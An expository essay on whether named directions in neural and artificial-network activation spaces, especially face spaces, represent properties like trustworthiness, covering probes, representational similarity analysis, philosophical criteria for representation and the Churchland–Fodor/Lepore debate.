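# Do directions in neural activation space mean anything? Face spaces in brains and artificial networks

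## Activation patterns, directions and what it means to represent something

When a person looks at a photograph of a face, many neurons in the visual system respond, each at its own rate. When a face-recognition program processes the same photograph, its artificial units take on numerical values. A researcher can write either response as a list of numbers and treat the list as the coordinates of a point. Faces that produce similar responses then lie close together, and researchers call the arrangement a face space. They also name directions in it, such as one that runs towards older faces and another that runs towards faces that look more dominant.

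It is less clear what such a name means. Suppose researchers show a network several hundred faces, ask people how trustworthy each face looks, and find a direction in the network's activity that predicts the ratings well. The network might represent trustworthiness, or it might represent the curve of the mouth, which influences the ratings. It might also carry information about trustworthiness as a by-product without using it.

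### Points, directions and projections

The activation space of a system has one axis for each neuron or unit. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) describes a pattern of activity in a brain region as a point in such a space, with each neuron's activity as one coordinate. Ten thousand neurons make a space of ten thousand dimensions, but two units are enough to illustrate the idea. If face A produces an activity of 3 in the first unit and 1 in the second, it is represented by the point (3, 1). Let faces B and C be represented by the points (1, 3) and (2, 2).

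A direction is a weighted combination of units. The weights (1, −1), for example, subtract the second unit's activity from the first's. Dividing both weights by √2 gives the direction a length of 1, so that positions along it are on the same scale as distances in the space. Applying these scaled weights to a pattern gives a single number, the pattern's projection on the direction. The projection is (3 − 1)/√2, or about 1.41, for A, about −1.41 for B and 0 for C.

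To compare two patterns or directions while ignoring their lengths, researchers use the cosine of the angle between them. They multiply matching coordinates, add the products, and divide by both lengths. The cosine is 0.6 for A and B and about 0.89 for A and C. Doubling both activities in A would change neither figure. In *Spaces in the Brain*, Balkenius and Gärdenfors (2016) use this cosine to measure the similarity of two population codes (patterns in which many neurons jointly encode a stimulus or a movement). They distinguish these neural spaces from the psychological spaces that researchers build from people's similarity judgements.

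A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that researchers fit to predict a property from activation patterns. Suppose people rate A at 7 for trustworthiness, B at 3 and C at 5. The rule "5, plus the first activity, minus the second" reproduces all three ratings, and its weights are the direction (1, −1). But "1 plus twice the first activity" and "9 minus twice the second" also reproduce them, because the two activities add up to 4 for each of these faces. The rules give different predictions only for new faces, such as one at (4, 1), for which they predict 8, 9 and 7. This is one reason researchers test a probe on examples they didn't use to fit it. The direction a probe yields therefore also depends on which faces the researchers used, and the problem gets worse when there are more units than faces.

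Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares representations without choosing a direction. As Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe it, researchers measure the activity pattern for each stimulus, calculate how dissimilar each pair of patterns is, and put the results in a matrix. They then compare that matrix with one from another brain region, another species, a computer model or a set of human judgements. Because only the dissimilarities are compared, researchers don't have to decide which neuron corresponds to which artificial unit.

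In the two-unit system, A and B are √8 (about 2.83) apart, and C is 1.41 from each. Suppose a three-unit system puts the same faces at (4, 0, 1), (0, 4, 1) and (2, 2, 1). Its distances are 5.66, 2.83 and 2.83, exactly double those in the two-unit system, so the two sets of distances have a correlation of 1. If another system put A and C 1 apart and B 3 from both, its distances would have a correlation of only 0.5 with those in the two-unit system. A real study needs far more than three pairs, and researchers compare the correlation they get with those they get after shuffling the stimulus labels.

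Probes and RSA are related. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* describes a linear decoder (the usual neuroscience term for a linear probe) as revealing a single projection of the geometry. The full matrix of distances captures what is available in any linear projection, provided the noise is equal in all directions.

### What a rotation leaves unchanged

We can describe the same three faces using axes rotated by 45 degrees, one along (1, −1)/√2 and the other along (1, 1)/√2.

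| Face | Original coordinates | Coordinates after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | (1.41, 2.83) |
| B | (1, 3) | (−1.41, 2.83) |
| C | (2, 2) | (0, 2.83) |

Every distance is the same as before: 2.83 from A to B, and 1.41 from C to each of them. But all the differences between the faces now lie on one axis. The other axis has the same value for all three. (Neurons cannot fire at a negative rate, but adding 2 to every value on the first axis would fix that without changing any distance.)

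Imagine two brains whose neurons respond in these two ways. A researcher recording from single neurons in the original brain would find that both neurons' responses vary from face to face, one rising as the other falls. In the rotated brain, only one neuron's response would vary, and the researcher might call it the trustworthiness neuron. RSA based on straight-line distance would give the same result for both brains.

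The distances show that the three faces lie on a line with C in the middle. They do not show whether that line follows one neuron's axis or cuts across several, or which end is which, since exchanging A and B leaves the matrix unchanged. They also do not show whether the line has to do with trustworthiness or something else, such as age. Kriegeskorte and Kievit write that the geometry of the points "defines the nature of the representation". This is reasonable if the question is which stimuli a system can tell apart and how easily, but it does not settle what a particular direction means. Something besides similarity structure has to pick out the meaningful directions, such as the way the rest of the system uses the activity.

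Whether a rotation changes the distance between two patterns depends on how distance is measured. Kriegeskorte and Kievit note that a popular measure is the correlation distance, which is 1 minus the correlation between the two patterns across units. A rotation can change this distance. In the example, the correlation between A and B goes from −1 to +1. The change is that large because there are only two units, but correlation distance also depends on the choice of axes when there are more.

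Real brains show something close to the rotation. *Stable and Dynamic Coding for Working Memory in Primate Prefrontal Cortex* (2017) reports recordings from monkeys remembering which of eight locations a cue had appeared in. The population code changed between the cue and the delay that followed, yet the distances between the neural responses to the eight locations had a correlation of 0.91 across the two periods. *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* (2026) describes a slower change, in which single neurons' responses to places drifted from session to session. The pattern of similarities between the population's responses to different places barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.957 between sessions, compared with 0.21 for shuffled data. Neither change is necessarily a pure rotation, but a direction fit to the activity at one time could easily fail at another,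 even though RSA would show almost perfect stability.

### Vehicle, content and three tests

Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle, the physical state that represents something, from its content, which is what it represents. The ink on a street map is a vehicle, and its content includes where streets cross, which the map can show incorrectly. Directions and distances in activation space are properties of the vehicle, but calling a direction "trustworthiness" is a claim about content.

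Machine-learning researchers often use "representation" for any internal activation, so the question about trustworthiness hardly arises. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects that on this usage every causal step between input and output counts as a representation, and calling something a representation no longer explains anything. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, also wants a stricter notion. She turns widespread ideas from the philosophy of cognitive science into three criteria that an experimenter could check in a language model, and they apply just as well to faces.

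The pattern of activity must carry information about the property, meaning that knowing the pattern reduces uncertainty about the property. If Z is the property and h is the activation pattern, the information is I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h), where H is entropy, a measure of average uncertainty. A yes-or-no property with even odds has an entropy of 1 bit. If a probe for it is wrong one time in ten, whichever answer it gives, at most 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the patterns carry at least 0.53 bits. Harding therefore counts the criterion as met whenever researchers can find a successful probe. She adds that a single activation vector carries no information by itself. The point (3, 1) is informative only because the system could have been at (1, 3) instead.

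The system must also use the information. Suppose that the later stages of the two-unit system only add the two activities together, perhaps to decide whether a face is present. The sum is 4 for A, B and C, and moving the activity along (1, −1) cannot affect the output, even though the probe still recovers every rating. Suppose instead that the later stages subtract the second activity from the first and use the result to choose whom to approach. Moving the activity along (1, −1) now changes that result, and if an experimenter moves both A and B to (2, 2), the system can no longer choose between them.

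Harding's test for use has the same form. An experimenter reduces the information that the activity carries about the property, leaves everything else as it was, and checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. In her example, a language model has to continue "the man with the children", and it gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If the intervention removed information about singular and plural, the two probabilities should end up near 50 per cent each. If the model switched to "was" instead, its performance would suffer, but that would not show whether the model had used information about singular and plural.

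This is difficult because nobody knows in advance how the later stages extract the information. Three different rules fitted the ratings of A, B and C, and the system might depend on any of them. Harding treats probes as stand-ins for the later stages, so the intervention should reduce the information relative to every successful probe that could plausibly resemble what those stages do. In practice, researchers train several probes and treat them as a sample. They often use only linear ones, assuming that networks encode many properties as directions (the linear representation hypothesis).

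Harding's remaining criterion is that the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. Suppose odd lighting makes a face that people rate at 3 produce the pattern (3, 1), and the later stages treat it as they treat A. If changing the pattern to (1, 3) improves the system's choice, the original pattern misrepresented the face. A system with no information about trustworthiness would have no such error to correct. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, restate the three criteria but reverse the test for error. They would insert the information into the activity for an input that lacks the property and see whether the model treats that input as if it had the property. I think the two tests provide evidence of unequal strength.

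 A successful insertion shows that an experimenter can produce an error, while a successful correction shows that the system had already made one.

With traits, we also have to decide what a state represents before we can say when it is wrong. A state that means "most people would find this face trustworthy" is wrong when it disagrees with people's ratings. If it means "this person is trustworthy", it is wrong when the person is dishonest, even if it matches the ratings.

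Yetman rejects the misrepresentation criterion. On Yetman's account, a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman leaves open whether these conditions are also necessary. Against Harding, Yetman argues that accuracy does not explain success by itself and that error does not explain failure. A driver who keeps to the highways does as well with a map of Toronto that is wrong about everything except the highways as with a perfect map, while a driver who holds a perfect map upside down will reliably get lost.

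The examples seem right, but they count against a narrower claim than the one Harding needs. The bad map still misrepresents the side streets even if no one drives down them, and Harding herself says that misrepresentation typically, though not always, makes performance worse. The examples do show that an experimenter cannot infer misrepresentation from failure without knowing how the system uses the state.

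Harding and Yetman also disagree about scope. Harding's criteria apply to one task at a time, whereas Yetman wants a representation to help explain behaviour across many tasks, as a map helps with any journey in the city. A direction that affects how a network matches photographs of the same person may have no effect on another task, so an experiment on one task could satisfy Harding's criteria but not Yetman's.

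### Specificity, invariance and rival labels

Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, bring together philosophers and neuroscientists and arrive at a similar list from the side of the brain. Their "sensitivity" is information about a feature, and their "functionality" is use. They add specificity and invariance. Writing s for the feature of interest, r for the neural response and n for some other feature, they define:

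- sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)
- specificity = I(s; r) / H(r)
- invariance = 1 − I(n; r | s) / H(r | s)

Specificity is the share of the response's variation that the feature explains, and it falls when the response also tracks something else. Invariance is high when changing something irrelevant, with the feature held fixed, doesn't change the response. Suppose half the faces in a set look trustworthy, and a response has four equally common levels, the upper two for trustworthy-looking faces and the lower two for the rest. Sensitivity is 1, because the response always shows whether a face looks trustworthy. Specificity is 0.5, because the response varies by 2 bits and only one of them concerns trustworthiness. Invariance to lighting is 0 if lighting determines which of the two levels occurs within each half, and 1 if random noise does. Brains are always noisy, so we shouldn't expect perfect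 specificity in them.

These measures depend on which other features the researcher thought to include. Pohl and colleagues give the example of someone who looks at apples and decides whether to eat them. If all the red apples in the experiment are ripe and all the green ones are unripe, a response to colour will look like a response to ripeness. To separate the two, the researcher can use a kind of apple that can be both green and ripe, and test whether the response still carries information about ripeness among apples of the same colour. The sensitivity to ripeness with colour held fixed is I(s; r | n) / H(s | n). A direction labelled "trustworthy" needs the same test, with smiling or any other visible feature that correlates with the ratings held fixed.

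### Why successful decoding meets only the information test

In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) argue against what they call the decoder's dictum, which says that if researchers can decode information from neural activity, they have strong evidence that the activity represents it. They think the dictum is false, but they first give the best case for it. If a group of neurons represents something, other neurons must be able to read it. A neuron that sums weighted inputs does roughly what a linear classifier does, so the brain should be able to extract whatever a linear classifier can. Neuroscientists distrust non-linear classifiers for this purpose because such classifiers can extract information that the brain could not use.

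However, a linear classifier will use any difference between conditions that happens to be in the data. Ritchie and colleagues cite a brain-imaging study in which a classifier reached an accuracy of 86 per cent for visual motion in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and only 65 per cent in V5/MT+, an area that specialises in motion. A bias in how V1 responds to different directions of motion appears to explain this result, though under the dictum it would make V1 the better candidate for representing motion.

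Failure to decode is also an unreliable guide to what a brain region represents. For example, a classifier could not recover a face's identity from imaging data in the anterior face patches of macaques, which belong to a set of brain regions that respond strongly to faces. Recordings from single neurons show that identity is strongly represented there. Despite such criticism, *Canonical template tracking*, a 2023 methods paper, still treats above-chance decoding as informative about the content of brain representations.

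Decoding is better evidence of representation when it is linked to behaviour. In one study that Ritchie and colleagues discuss, people judged shapes while researchers scanned their brains. The researchers could decode the shape's category from both early visual cortex and the lateral occipital cortex, a later area, but only decoding from the later area depended on whether the person had answered correctly. Ritchie and colleagues still do not think this is enough, since a region can carry information that merely correlates with what the brain uses elsewhere. They would prefer a psychological model that links the layout of the activation space to behaviour. One such model predicts that people respond faster to stimuli whose patterns lie further from the classifier's boundary, and experiments support this prediction.

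Pohl and colleagues also ask for causal evidence, because correlations alone cannot show that a system uses the information. They cite an experiment in which researchers electrically stimulated neurons that responded most strongly to a particular direction of motion, and the animals' reports of what they saw shifted towards that direction. The equivalent test for a trait direction would be to push the activity along it and see whether the system's behaviour changes as we would expect from its label. Most such experiments on brains are invasive, and researchers have done them mainly in monkeys, but they can alter any unit in an artificial network.

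A push along the "trustworthy" direction may also change the information the activity carries about smiling. Harding suggests comparing its effects with those of random pushes of the same size, and testing on inputs that have one property without the other. If no intervention can change one without the other, she allows that there may be no fact about which of the two the pattern represents.

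## Churchland's face network and the dispute over what its dimensions mean

Around 1990 Garrison Cottrell, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, built a small neural network that could tell faces apart. The philosopher Paul Churchland used it as an example of how a brain might have concepts. On his view, a concept is a position or region in a space, so it matters what the dimensions stand for. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, argue that Churchland never explained what they stand for, and confused dimensions that stand for neurons with dimensions that stand for properties of faces.

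### How the network worked

Churchland's 1995 book *The Engine of Reason, the Seat of the Soul* describes a version of the face network with a grid of 64 by 64 input units, 80 hidden units (the units between input and output) and 8 output units. Cottrell trained it on 64 photographs of 11 people and 13 pictures without a face. Its outputs indicated whether a picture showed a face, whether the person was male or female, and who the person was. *EMPATH*, a paper by Cottrell and Janet Metcalfe, describes a later version in detail.

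The later version learned from 160 photographs of ten men and ten women, all psychology students, who each pretended to feel eight emotions. The researchers lined up the eyes and mouths, reduced each picture to 64 by 64 pixels, and evened out the brightness and contrast so that the network couldn't rely on them. They then trained a network with 4,096 input units, 40 hidden units and 4,096 output units to reproduce whatever picture it received. The hidden layer had to represent 4,096 numbers with only 40, so the network could reproduce the pictures only by picking up regularities in them. At this stage the researchers gave the network no names or information about anyone's sex.

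The researchers then fed the 40 hidden activities into a new layer, which had one unit for each name and also classified the face as male or female. Each new unit takes a weighted sum of the hidden activities, so it is in effect a linear probe. The new layer got everyone's sex right and made one mistake about identity, when it mistook one woman for another. Emotions were harder, and the researchers added a layer of 20 units for them. The students hadn't managed to look clearly bored or miserable, and at first the network was much better at recognizing positive expressions than negative ones.

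The scores for sex and identity are less impressive than they sound, because they come from the same photographs the researchers used to train the new layer. A network that can identify all twenty people can also sort them into any two groups by adding up the outputs of the name units for one group. The new layer could probably have learned to sort them by whether their surnames came in the first half of the alphabet. Perfect accuracy on sex therefore doesn't show that the hidden layer had encoded any feature common to men's faces. For emotions, the researchers did test new people, using 40 photographs of five students, and accuracy on these fell as training went on.

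Cottrell and Metcalfe also tried to find out what the hidden units responded to. They displayed the units' receptive fields (the pattern of input each unit responds to) as pictures, but saw only white noise. So they calculated the principal components of the hidden activities for all 160 photographs. These are the directions along which the activities vary most, each at right angles to the others. They fed these components through the half of the network that turns hidden activities back into a picture, and got images of whole faces. They called such whole-face features holons.

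In this network, certain combinations of units made recognisable pictures, while single units didn't. But the principal components depend on how these particular photographs vary, and the direction the new layer used to tell men from women may not be any of them.

### Concepts as places in a space

Churchland introduced his idea using a simplified face space with three axes, each standing for a facial feature such as nose width. A face's position along each axis represents its value for that feature, so faces close together in the space should look alike. Churchland thought a realistic version would need at least twenty dimensions. He also treated categories spatially. In the face network, the hidden patterns for male faces fell in one region and those for female faces in another, each around a typical case. He took regions like these to be concepts.

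This view is called state-space semantics. It belongs to a research programme that began in the mid-1980s with problems such as perceptual recognition and the production of movement, as Churchland (1998) recounts in *Toward a Cognitive Neurobiology of the Moral Virtues*. State-space semantics was appealing partly because it offered a way round an old problem about meaning. Two people rarely have all the same beliefs about anything, so if a person's beliefs determine what their concepts mean, hardly anyone shares a concept. But distance in a state space is a matter of degree, so two people's concepts could be close together without being identical.

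The simplified space is a poor picture of the actual network. *EMPATH* describes no unit or component for nose width, and Cottrell contrasts holons with the distances between facial parts that an earlier recognition system measured. The network's errors also differed from people's. Ten people and ten trained networks judged whether each photograph was a good example of each emotion. The networks sometimes accepted "angry" for a delighted or pleased face, which people hardly ever did. This may be partly because the researchers set the threshold so that the networks accepted labels as often as people did. Still, the difference is a reason not to assume that faces close together in a network's space look alike to us.

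### What the dimensions would have to explain

Fodor and Lepore doubt that similarity of meaning would be much use even if Churchland could define it. Being comatose on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if he is only comatose. An imitation diamond is similar to a diamond, but it won't satisfy someone who wants a diamond. Similar things are always similar in some respect, and it can matter a great deal which respect that is. In a face space the respects are the dimensions, which Fodor and Lepore's other objections concern.

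Fodor and Lepore first question the choice of dimensions. If we replaced the axis for nose width with one for the weight of the face's owner, the distances would no longer predict which faces look alike. Evidence about perception therefore rules out some choices, but it leaves many open because rotating the axes doesn't change the distances. Fodor and Lepore also ask why the fact that typical apples are red should give apples a position in a space of colours, rather than give red a position in a space of fruits.

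Adding more dimensions makes this worse. A space represents how similar two concepts are along its dimensions, but not how the dimensions themselves are related in meaning. If trustworthiness and kindness each get an axis, the space doesn't represent how the two are connected. If every concept gets its own axis, there is no theory left. Older theories of meaning, which defined a concept by a list of yes-or-no features, had the same problem, and Fodor and Lepore point out that such a list is just a space whose axes have only two values. They suspect that the problem doesn't bother Churchland because he assumes that only sensory properties can be dimensions. That would settle which properties count as dimensions, but it would commit him to an empiricism they find very implausible.

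Fodor and Lepore next object that positions in the space can't explain what its dimensions mean. A position far along the nose-width axis represents a wide nose only because the axis already stands for nose width. The axis can't get that meaning from a position in the same space, and if it got it from a position in another space, we would have to explain that space's dimensions too. As they understand him, Churchland came to accept this and said that dimensions get their meaning from causal connections with the world. For example, a dimension stands for redness because of how it is causally related to red things. Fodor and Lepore don't object to this, but they ask why it should apply only to dimensions. If red things can give the concept RED its meaning, dogs can give DOG its meaning, and we no longer need DOG's position in the space to explain what it means.

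This seems right about where meaning comes from, but positions could still carry the meaning, as marks on a map do. The region for male faces could mean "male" because male faces produce activity there. But then Churchland couldn't say that the region gets its meaning from its coordinates.

Fodor and Lepore also ask how people whose spaces have different dimensions can share a concept. Suppose you believe that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and I have never heard of Guadalajara. Your concept of Nebraska has a position on a dimension that my space lacks. The distance between our concepts is therefore undefined, and coordinates alone cannot determine how similar they are. Even people with the same dimensions may weight them differently. For example, they may disagree about whether being well read matters for philosophers but not engineers, or the reverse. This objection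 is the most awkward one for Churchland, because his theory was supposed to show how people with different beliefs can have similar concepts.

### Facial features and neurons as axes

Churchland answered by citing a way to compare networks with different numbers of units. Fodor and Lepore reply that this answers a different question. They contrast two diagrams from his 1995 book. He labelled the axes of the first, a simplified face space, with features of faces. The second is a cube showing the hidden layer of NETtalk, a network that converts written English into speech sounds, and he labelled its axes with the names of neurons. A coordinate in the first diagram describes a face, for example as having a wide nose, while a coordinate in the second only shows how active a neuron is.

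The axes of the face diagram are semantic dimensions, and those of the NETtalk diagram are neural dimensions. Two systems can differ in one kind of dimension and not the other. The network in *EMPATH* has 40 neural dimensions in its hidden layer, but we can't infer from this how many properties of faces it represents. Fodor and Lepore think it is reasonable to ask how creatures with different numbers of neurons can be in similar brain states, but that this isn't a question about meaning. They compare it to asking how a jet and a diesel can both be engines.

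Fodor and Lepore point out that even if every thought is a brain state, it doesn't follow that corresponding states in two differently sized brains mean the same thing. Churchland would need an argument for that, and they find none in his work.

### What Laakso and Cottrell measured

Churchland relied on a method of comparing networks from Aarre Laakso and Cottrell, which Shea (2003) describes in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*. The researchers train two networks on the same samples until both classify most of them correctly. They then present all the samples again, without further training, and record the hidden activity each one produces. Within each network, they calculate the distance between the activity patterns for every pair of samples and rank the pairs by distance. They compare the two rankings using a statistic called Guttman's point alienation,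 which is +1 if the rankings are the same and −1 if they are completely opposed.

Like representational similarity analysis, this works for networks with different numbers of units, but it uses only the order of the distances. Suppose two shades of red are 1 apart in one network, and a blue is 4 from one of them and 5 from the other. If the corresponding distances in another network are 0.2, 3 and 3.1, the score is +1, even though the proportions differ.

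Laakso and Cottrell tested the measure on networks that sorted 627 samples from the *Munsell Book of Color* into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They encoded the colours in four ways, which needed 96, 12, 5 and 1 input units, and varied the hidden layer from 1 to 10 units. Shea reports that the hidden layers of any two networks scored highly if both had at least three hidden units. The input layers did not score highly against each other, so the similarity must have come from training rather than from how the researchers encoded the colours. However, training on the same task does not always produce this similarity. Shea cites work by Dawson and colleagues (2000) in which networks trained on the same task arranged their samples quite differently, although that study used another method of comparison.

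Churchland took this result as a decisive answer to Fodor and Lepore and changed his theory to fit it. He now held that a point's meaning depends on its position relative to the other meaningful points and on its causal relations to lasting features of the environment. On this view, meaning no longer depended on the axes, so rotating them would not change it.

We can use the measure to compare networks with different numbers of neural dimensions. Churchland explains that if the points form a solid of the same shape in both networks, each solid lies within a subspace of the same number of dimensions, and we can compare the solids there. Fodor and Lepore argue that this does not work for semantic dimensions. Suppose my concept of a rock depends only on hardness, colour and weight. You have these dimensions and another for how animate things are, and you think rocks are more animate than turtles.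 My space fits inside yours, but Fodor and Lepore doubt that our concepts of a rock are similar.

We can apply Laakso and Cottrell's measure to a simpler version of this example. Say the first person has only a dimension for hardness, with a rock at 9, a turtle at 6 and a pillow at 1. The second person agrees about hardness but also has a dimension for animacy, with the rock at 9, the turtle at 5 and the pillow at 0. The third person has a more ordinary view of animacy, with the turtle at 7 and the other two at 0.

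| | Rock to turtle | Turtle to pillow | Rock to pillow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardness only | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Hardness, and rocks are highly animate | 5 | 7.1 | 12.0 |
| Hardness, and only turtles are animate | 7.6 | 8.6 | 8 |

The first two people rank the pairs in the same order, so the measure gives them a perfect score. The third person ranks them differently and scores lower, even though the second person has the strange beliefs. A perfect score would be much less likely with hundreds of concepts, but the score would still depend on how much the new dimension changes the ranking, which can differ from how much it changes what the concepts mean.

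Laakso and Cottrell's networks avoid this problem because they all had the same samples and the same five output categories. The researchers had decided what the outputs meant before they compared the networks. This was a sensible design, but the results can't show how distances would determine meaning without that prior decision.

Fodor and Lepore add that if we classify brain states by what they do, the method doesn't guarantee a match even between brain states. A pattern of activity that makes an animal flee might cause something else, or nothing, if the same neurons, with the same connections to each other, were part of a larger brain. More recent critics of representational similarity analysis make related points. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues suggest that incorrect inferences about mechanism may explain contradictory findings about whether deep networks resemble primate vision. Brown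 and Farivar, in *The topology of representational geometry*, argue that comparing pairwise distances cannot even capture the shape of a representational space.

Francisco Calvo Garzón raised the opposite problem in 2003: the measure can miss content that two networks share. According to Shea, he argued that networks trained on different samples, or on the same samples in a different order, will almost certainly arrange their points differently. Two people who learned colours from different objects might then get a low score, even though both can recognise red. Shea thinks that a high score is good evidence of shared content when two networks learned the same task from the same samples, but that networks can share content without a high score.

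### Clusters as the bearers of content

Shea thinks the debate went wrong because people assumed that each hidden unit stands for a property and that a pattern of activity stands for a mixture of these properties. On that assumption, adding a unit changes what every pattern means. He proposes instead that the vehicles of content are clusters, groups of patterns that lie close together in the hidden layer's activation space. Networks with different numbers of units can have clusters with the same contents.

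Shea has two reasons for choosing clusters. Patterns that are close together pass similar activity on to the next layer, whatever the weights are, so the network treats them alike. Clusters also help explain how networks handle new examples. A new example often produces activity in a cluster formed during training, and the network classifies it correctly if it shares the relevant property with the cluster's other members. NETtalk's hidden layer separated vowels from consonants, although its outputs were individual speech sounds. Shea contrasts this with a network that learned to pick out photographs containing tanks and then failed on a new batch. It had learned to detect differences in light, because all the tank photographs in the original set were taken in the morning and all the others in the afternoon.

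To find out what a cluster represents, we look for a property that its members share and that distinguishes them from those of other clusters. The property must also be relevant, causally or by definition, to what the network's outputs represent. If an example without that property produces activity in the cluster, the cluster misrepresents it. This can happen even when the final output is correct by luck, so the account allows for the kind of internal error that Harding's criteria require.

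This gives Shea replies to all three of Fodor and Lepore's questions about dimensions. First, the task limits which properties a cluster can stand for. Second, there is no regress, because the meaning of the outputs comes from outside the space. In an artificial network it comes from the trainer's intentions, and Shea suggests that in animals it could come from evolved purposes. Third, two networks with different dimensions can still agree in content, even if they arrange the same clusters differently, as Calvo Garzón expects them to. A cluster's content is only the property it refers to. Its position relative to other clusters helps us identify it but is not part of that content.

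Shea says that Fodor and Lepore treated each hidden unit as a semantic dimension, which seems unfair, since their main complaint was that Churchland had confused the two. His theory answers part of their objection by explaining how networks with different hidden layers can share a category such as "vowel". But he says that it doesn't extend to conceptual representations, and their objection still stands for these, since Fodor and Lepore's examples are concepts, such as those of Nebraska and a rock.

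The face network in *EMPATH* is a useful test of Shea's theory. Suppose its hidden activity formed one cluster for men and another for women before the researchers added the layer that classifies faces. At that point the network's only task was to reproduce pixels, so by Shea's rule each cluster could represent only something relevant to that task, perhaps a typical pattern of light and dark. Once the new layer uses these clusters to tell men from women, they can represent a person's sex, even though the hidden activity has not changed. Shea argues that his approach extends to networks that learn without labelled examples, but something still has to determine what the network's activity is for.

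### Is a face space organised or structural?

A pattern is either in a cluster or outside it, so clusters suit categories such as male and female. A direction labelled "trustworthy", however, is supposed to represent a matter of degree. Shea (2023), in *Organized representations forming a computationally useful processing structure*, discusses representations of this kind, which he says come in "organised families". In such a family, a single rule links every vehicle to its content, so that similar vehicles have similar contents.

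Honeybees, for example, dance to show other bees how far away nectar is, and more waggles mean a greater distance. If four waggles mean 400 metres, the other bees can respond correctly even if no bee has ever found nectar at that distance. Paul Revere's lanterns were not organised in this way. One lantern meant the British were coming by land and two meant by sea, but two lanterns did not stand for more of anything.

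Some neurons fire faster when there are more objects in view, and they too form an organised family. If a third neuron adds up the firing rates of two such neurons, its own rate can represent the total number of objects. The calculation works because similar rates stand for similar numbers, so a little noise makes the total only slightly wrong.

Yet the difference between two dances doesn't itself represent anything, because no bee compares them. The same is true of the difference between two possible firing rates of a number neuron. In a structural representation, a relation between representations itself represents a relation between the things they stand for. On a map, the distance between two dots represents the distance between two towns. Shea argues that place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that are each active when an animal is in a particular place, work like this when the brain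 calculates possible routes. One place cell's activation of another represents that the two places are near each other, and the brain can compare chains of activity to find the shortest route.

A researcher can plot the geometry of either an organised family or a map, so a plot of a face space does not show which of the two it is. That depends on whether the system itself uses the distances between patterns. The network in *EMPATH* processes one face at a time and never compares the patterns for two faces, so it does not represent the distance between them. By Shea's definition, its face space is therefore not a structural representation, though it could still be an organised family.

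This is plausible for the half of the network that reproduces the picture. A small change in the hidden activity makes a small change in the picture, and the network relies on this to reproduce new combinations of features. For telling men from women, it depends on how later processing uses the hidden activity. If later processing used only which side of a boundary a pattern was on, differences within each side would mean nothing, and the two regions would work more like Revere's lanterns. If it also used how far the pattern was from the boundary, the distance could represent how masculine or feminine a face looks.

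A system that keeps the patterns for two faces and uses the distance between them to judge how alike the faces are would be a better candidate for a structural representation. Modern face-recognition networks produce patterns for such comparisons. Because the distance affects the judgment, it could represent how different the faces are. But that would not show that any particular direction in the space has its own meaning.

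Shea considers a direction in activation space along which a network's patterns vary with how dominant faces look. Each person has their own region of the space, and the regions are arranged along that direction from less to more dominant. If later processing relies on this arrangement, a pattern can represent both who someone is and how dominant they are. If it doesn't, the arrangement carries information about dominance without representing it.

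Even if the system uses the direction, the label might be wrong. Shea notes that if the number neurons' firing rates also correlate with the total area of the objects, the same addition circuit is equally suited to calculating area. He thinks the system's task helps to decide between the two. Similarly, a direction that varies with dominance might vary just as closely with jaw width. "Dominance" would be the better label if the system used the direction to decide whom to avoid, and "jaw width" would be better if the system used it only to draw chins.

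## Quality spaces built from judgements of how alike faces look

Psychologists can build a face space without recording from neurons, by asking people how alike faces look. A long tradition in psychology and philosophy treats such judgements as a guide to experience. Red looks more like orange than like green, and many in this tradition think this resemblance is part of what it is like to see red. A quality space arranges a person's experiences by how similar they seem to that person. For colours, its dimensions are hue, saturation and brightness. Researchers have no agreed list of dimensions for faces, so one who calls a dimension "dominance" needs some other basis for the name.

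### From judgements to distances

Fleming and Shea, in *Quality space computations for consciousness*, describe several ways to collect these judgements. People can rate pairs of faces for similarity, arrange pictures so that similar ones are close together, or pick the odd one out of three. The result is a table with a number for every pair. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs for n faces, so 20 faces make 190 pairs and 200 faces make 19,900.

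As *Examining Similarity Structure* describes, multidimensional scaling uses this table to give each face a position in a space with few dimensions, so that the distances between positions match the judged dissimilarities. The distance between faces i and j is d = √Σ(xᵢₐ − xⱼₐ)², where xᵢₐ is the position of face i on dimension a and the sum runs over all the dimensions.

Suppose people judge faces P and Q to be 3 apart, P and R to be 4 apart, and Q and R to be 5 apart. Placing P at (0, 0), Q at (3, 0) and R at (0, 4) reproduces all three judgements. Often no exact solution exists. For example, four faces that all look equally different, with every dissimilarity equal to 1, can't be placed exactly on a flat map. About the best the program can do in two dimensions is a square with sides of 0.85 and diagonals of 1.21. In three dimensions, the faces fit exactly at the corners of a triangular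 pyramid. Researchers usually add dimensions until they judge the mismatch small enough.

Rotating the map leaves every distance unchanged, as it does in activation space, so the judgements don't determine the directions of the axes. The axes also have no labels. *Multidimensional Scaling Applied to Histogram-Based DNA Analysis* makes the same point about maps of genetic data, which researchers read by looking at which points are close together. *Networks of Emotion Concepts* describes the meaning of the dimensions as "an interpretation of the experimenter and not objective".

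A researcher can find out how old the people in the photographs are and look for the direction on the map of similarity judgements that best predicts their ages. How well it predicts them is an objective matter. But this is a probe fitted to judgements instead of neurons, and the amount of grey hair might predict the faces' positions along that direction equally well.

### Valentine's face space

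In 1991 the psychologist Tim Valentine proposed that people represent faces as points in a psychological space. *Face-space* (Valentine, Lewis and Hills, 2014) reviews the idea and the research it led to. In this space, similar faces lie close together, and the average of the faces a person has encountered lies at the centre, where faces are most densely packed. Valentine deliberately left open how many dimensions the space has and what they represent. They could be measurements, such as the distance between the eyes, or overall properties, such as age or masculinity.

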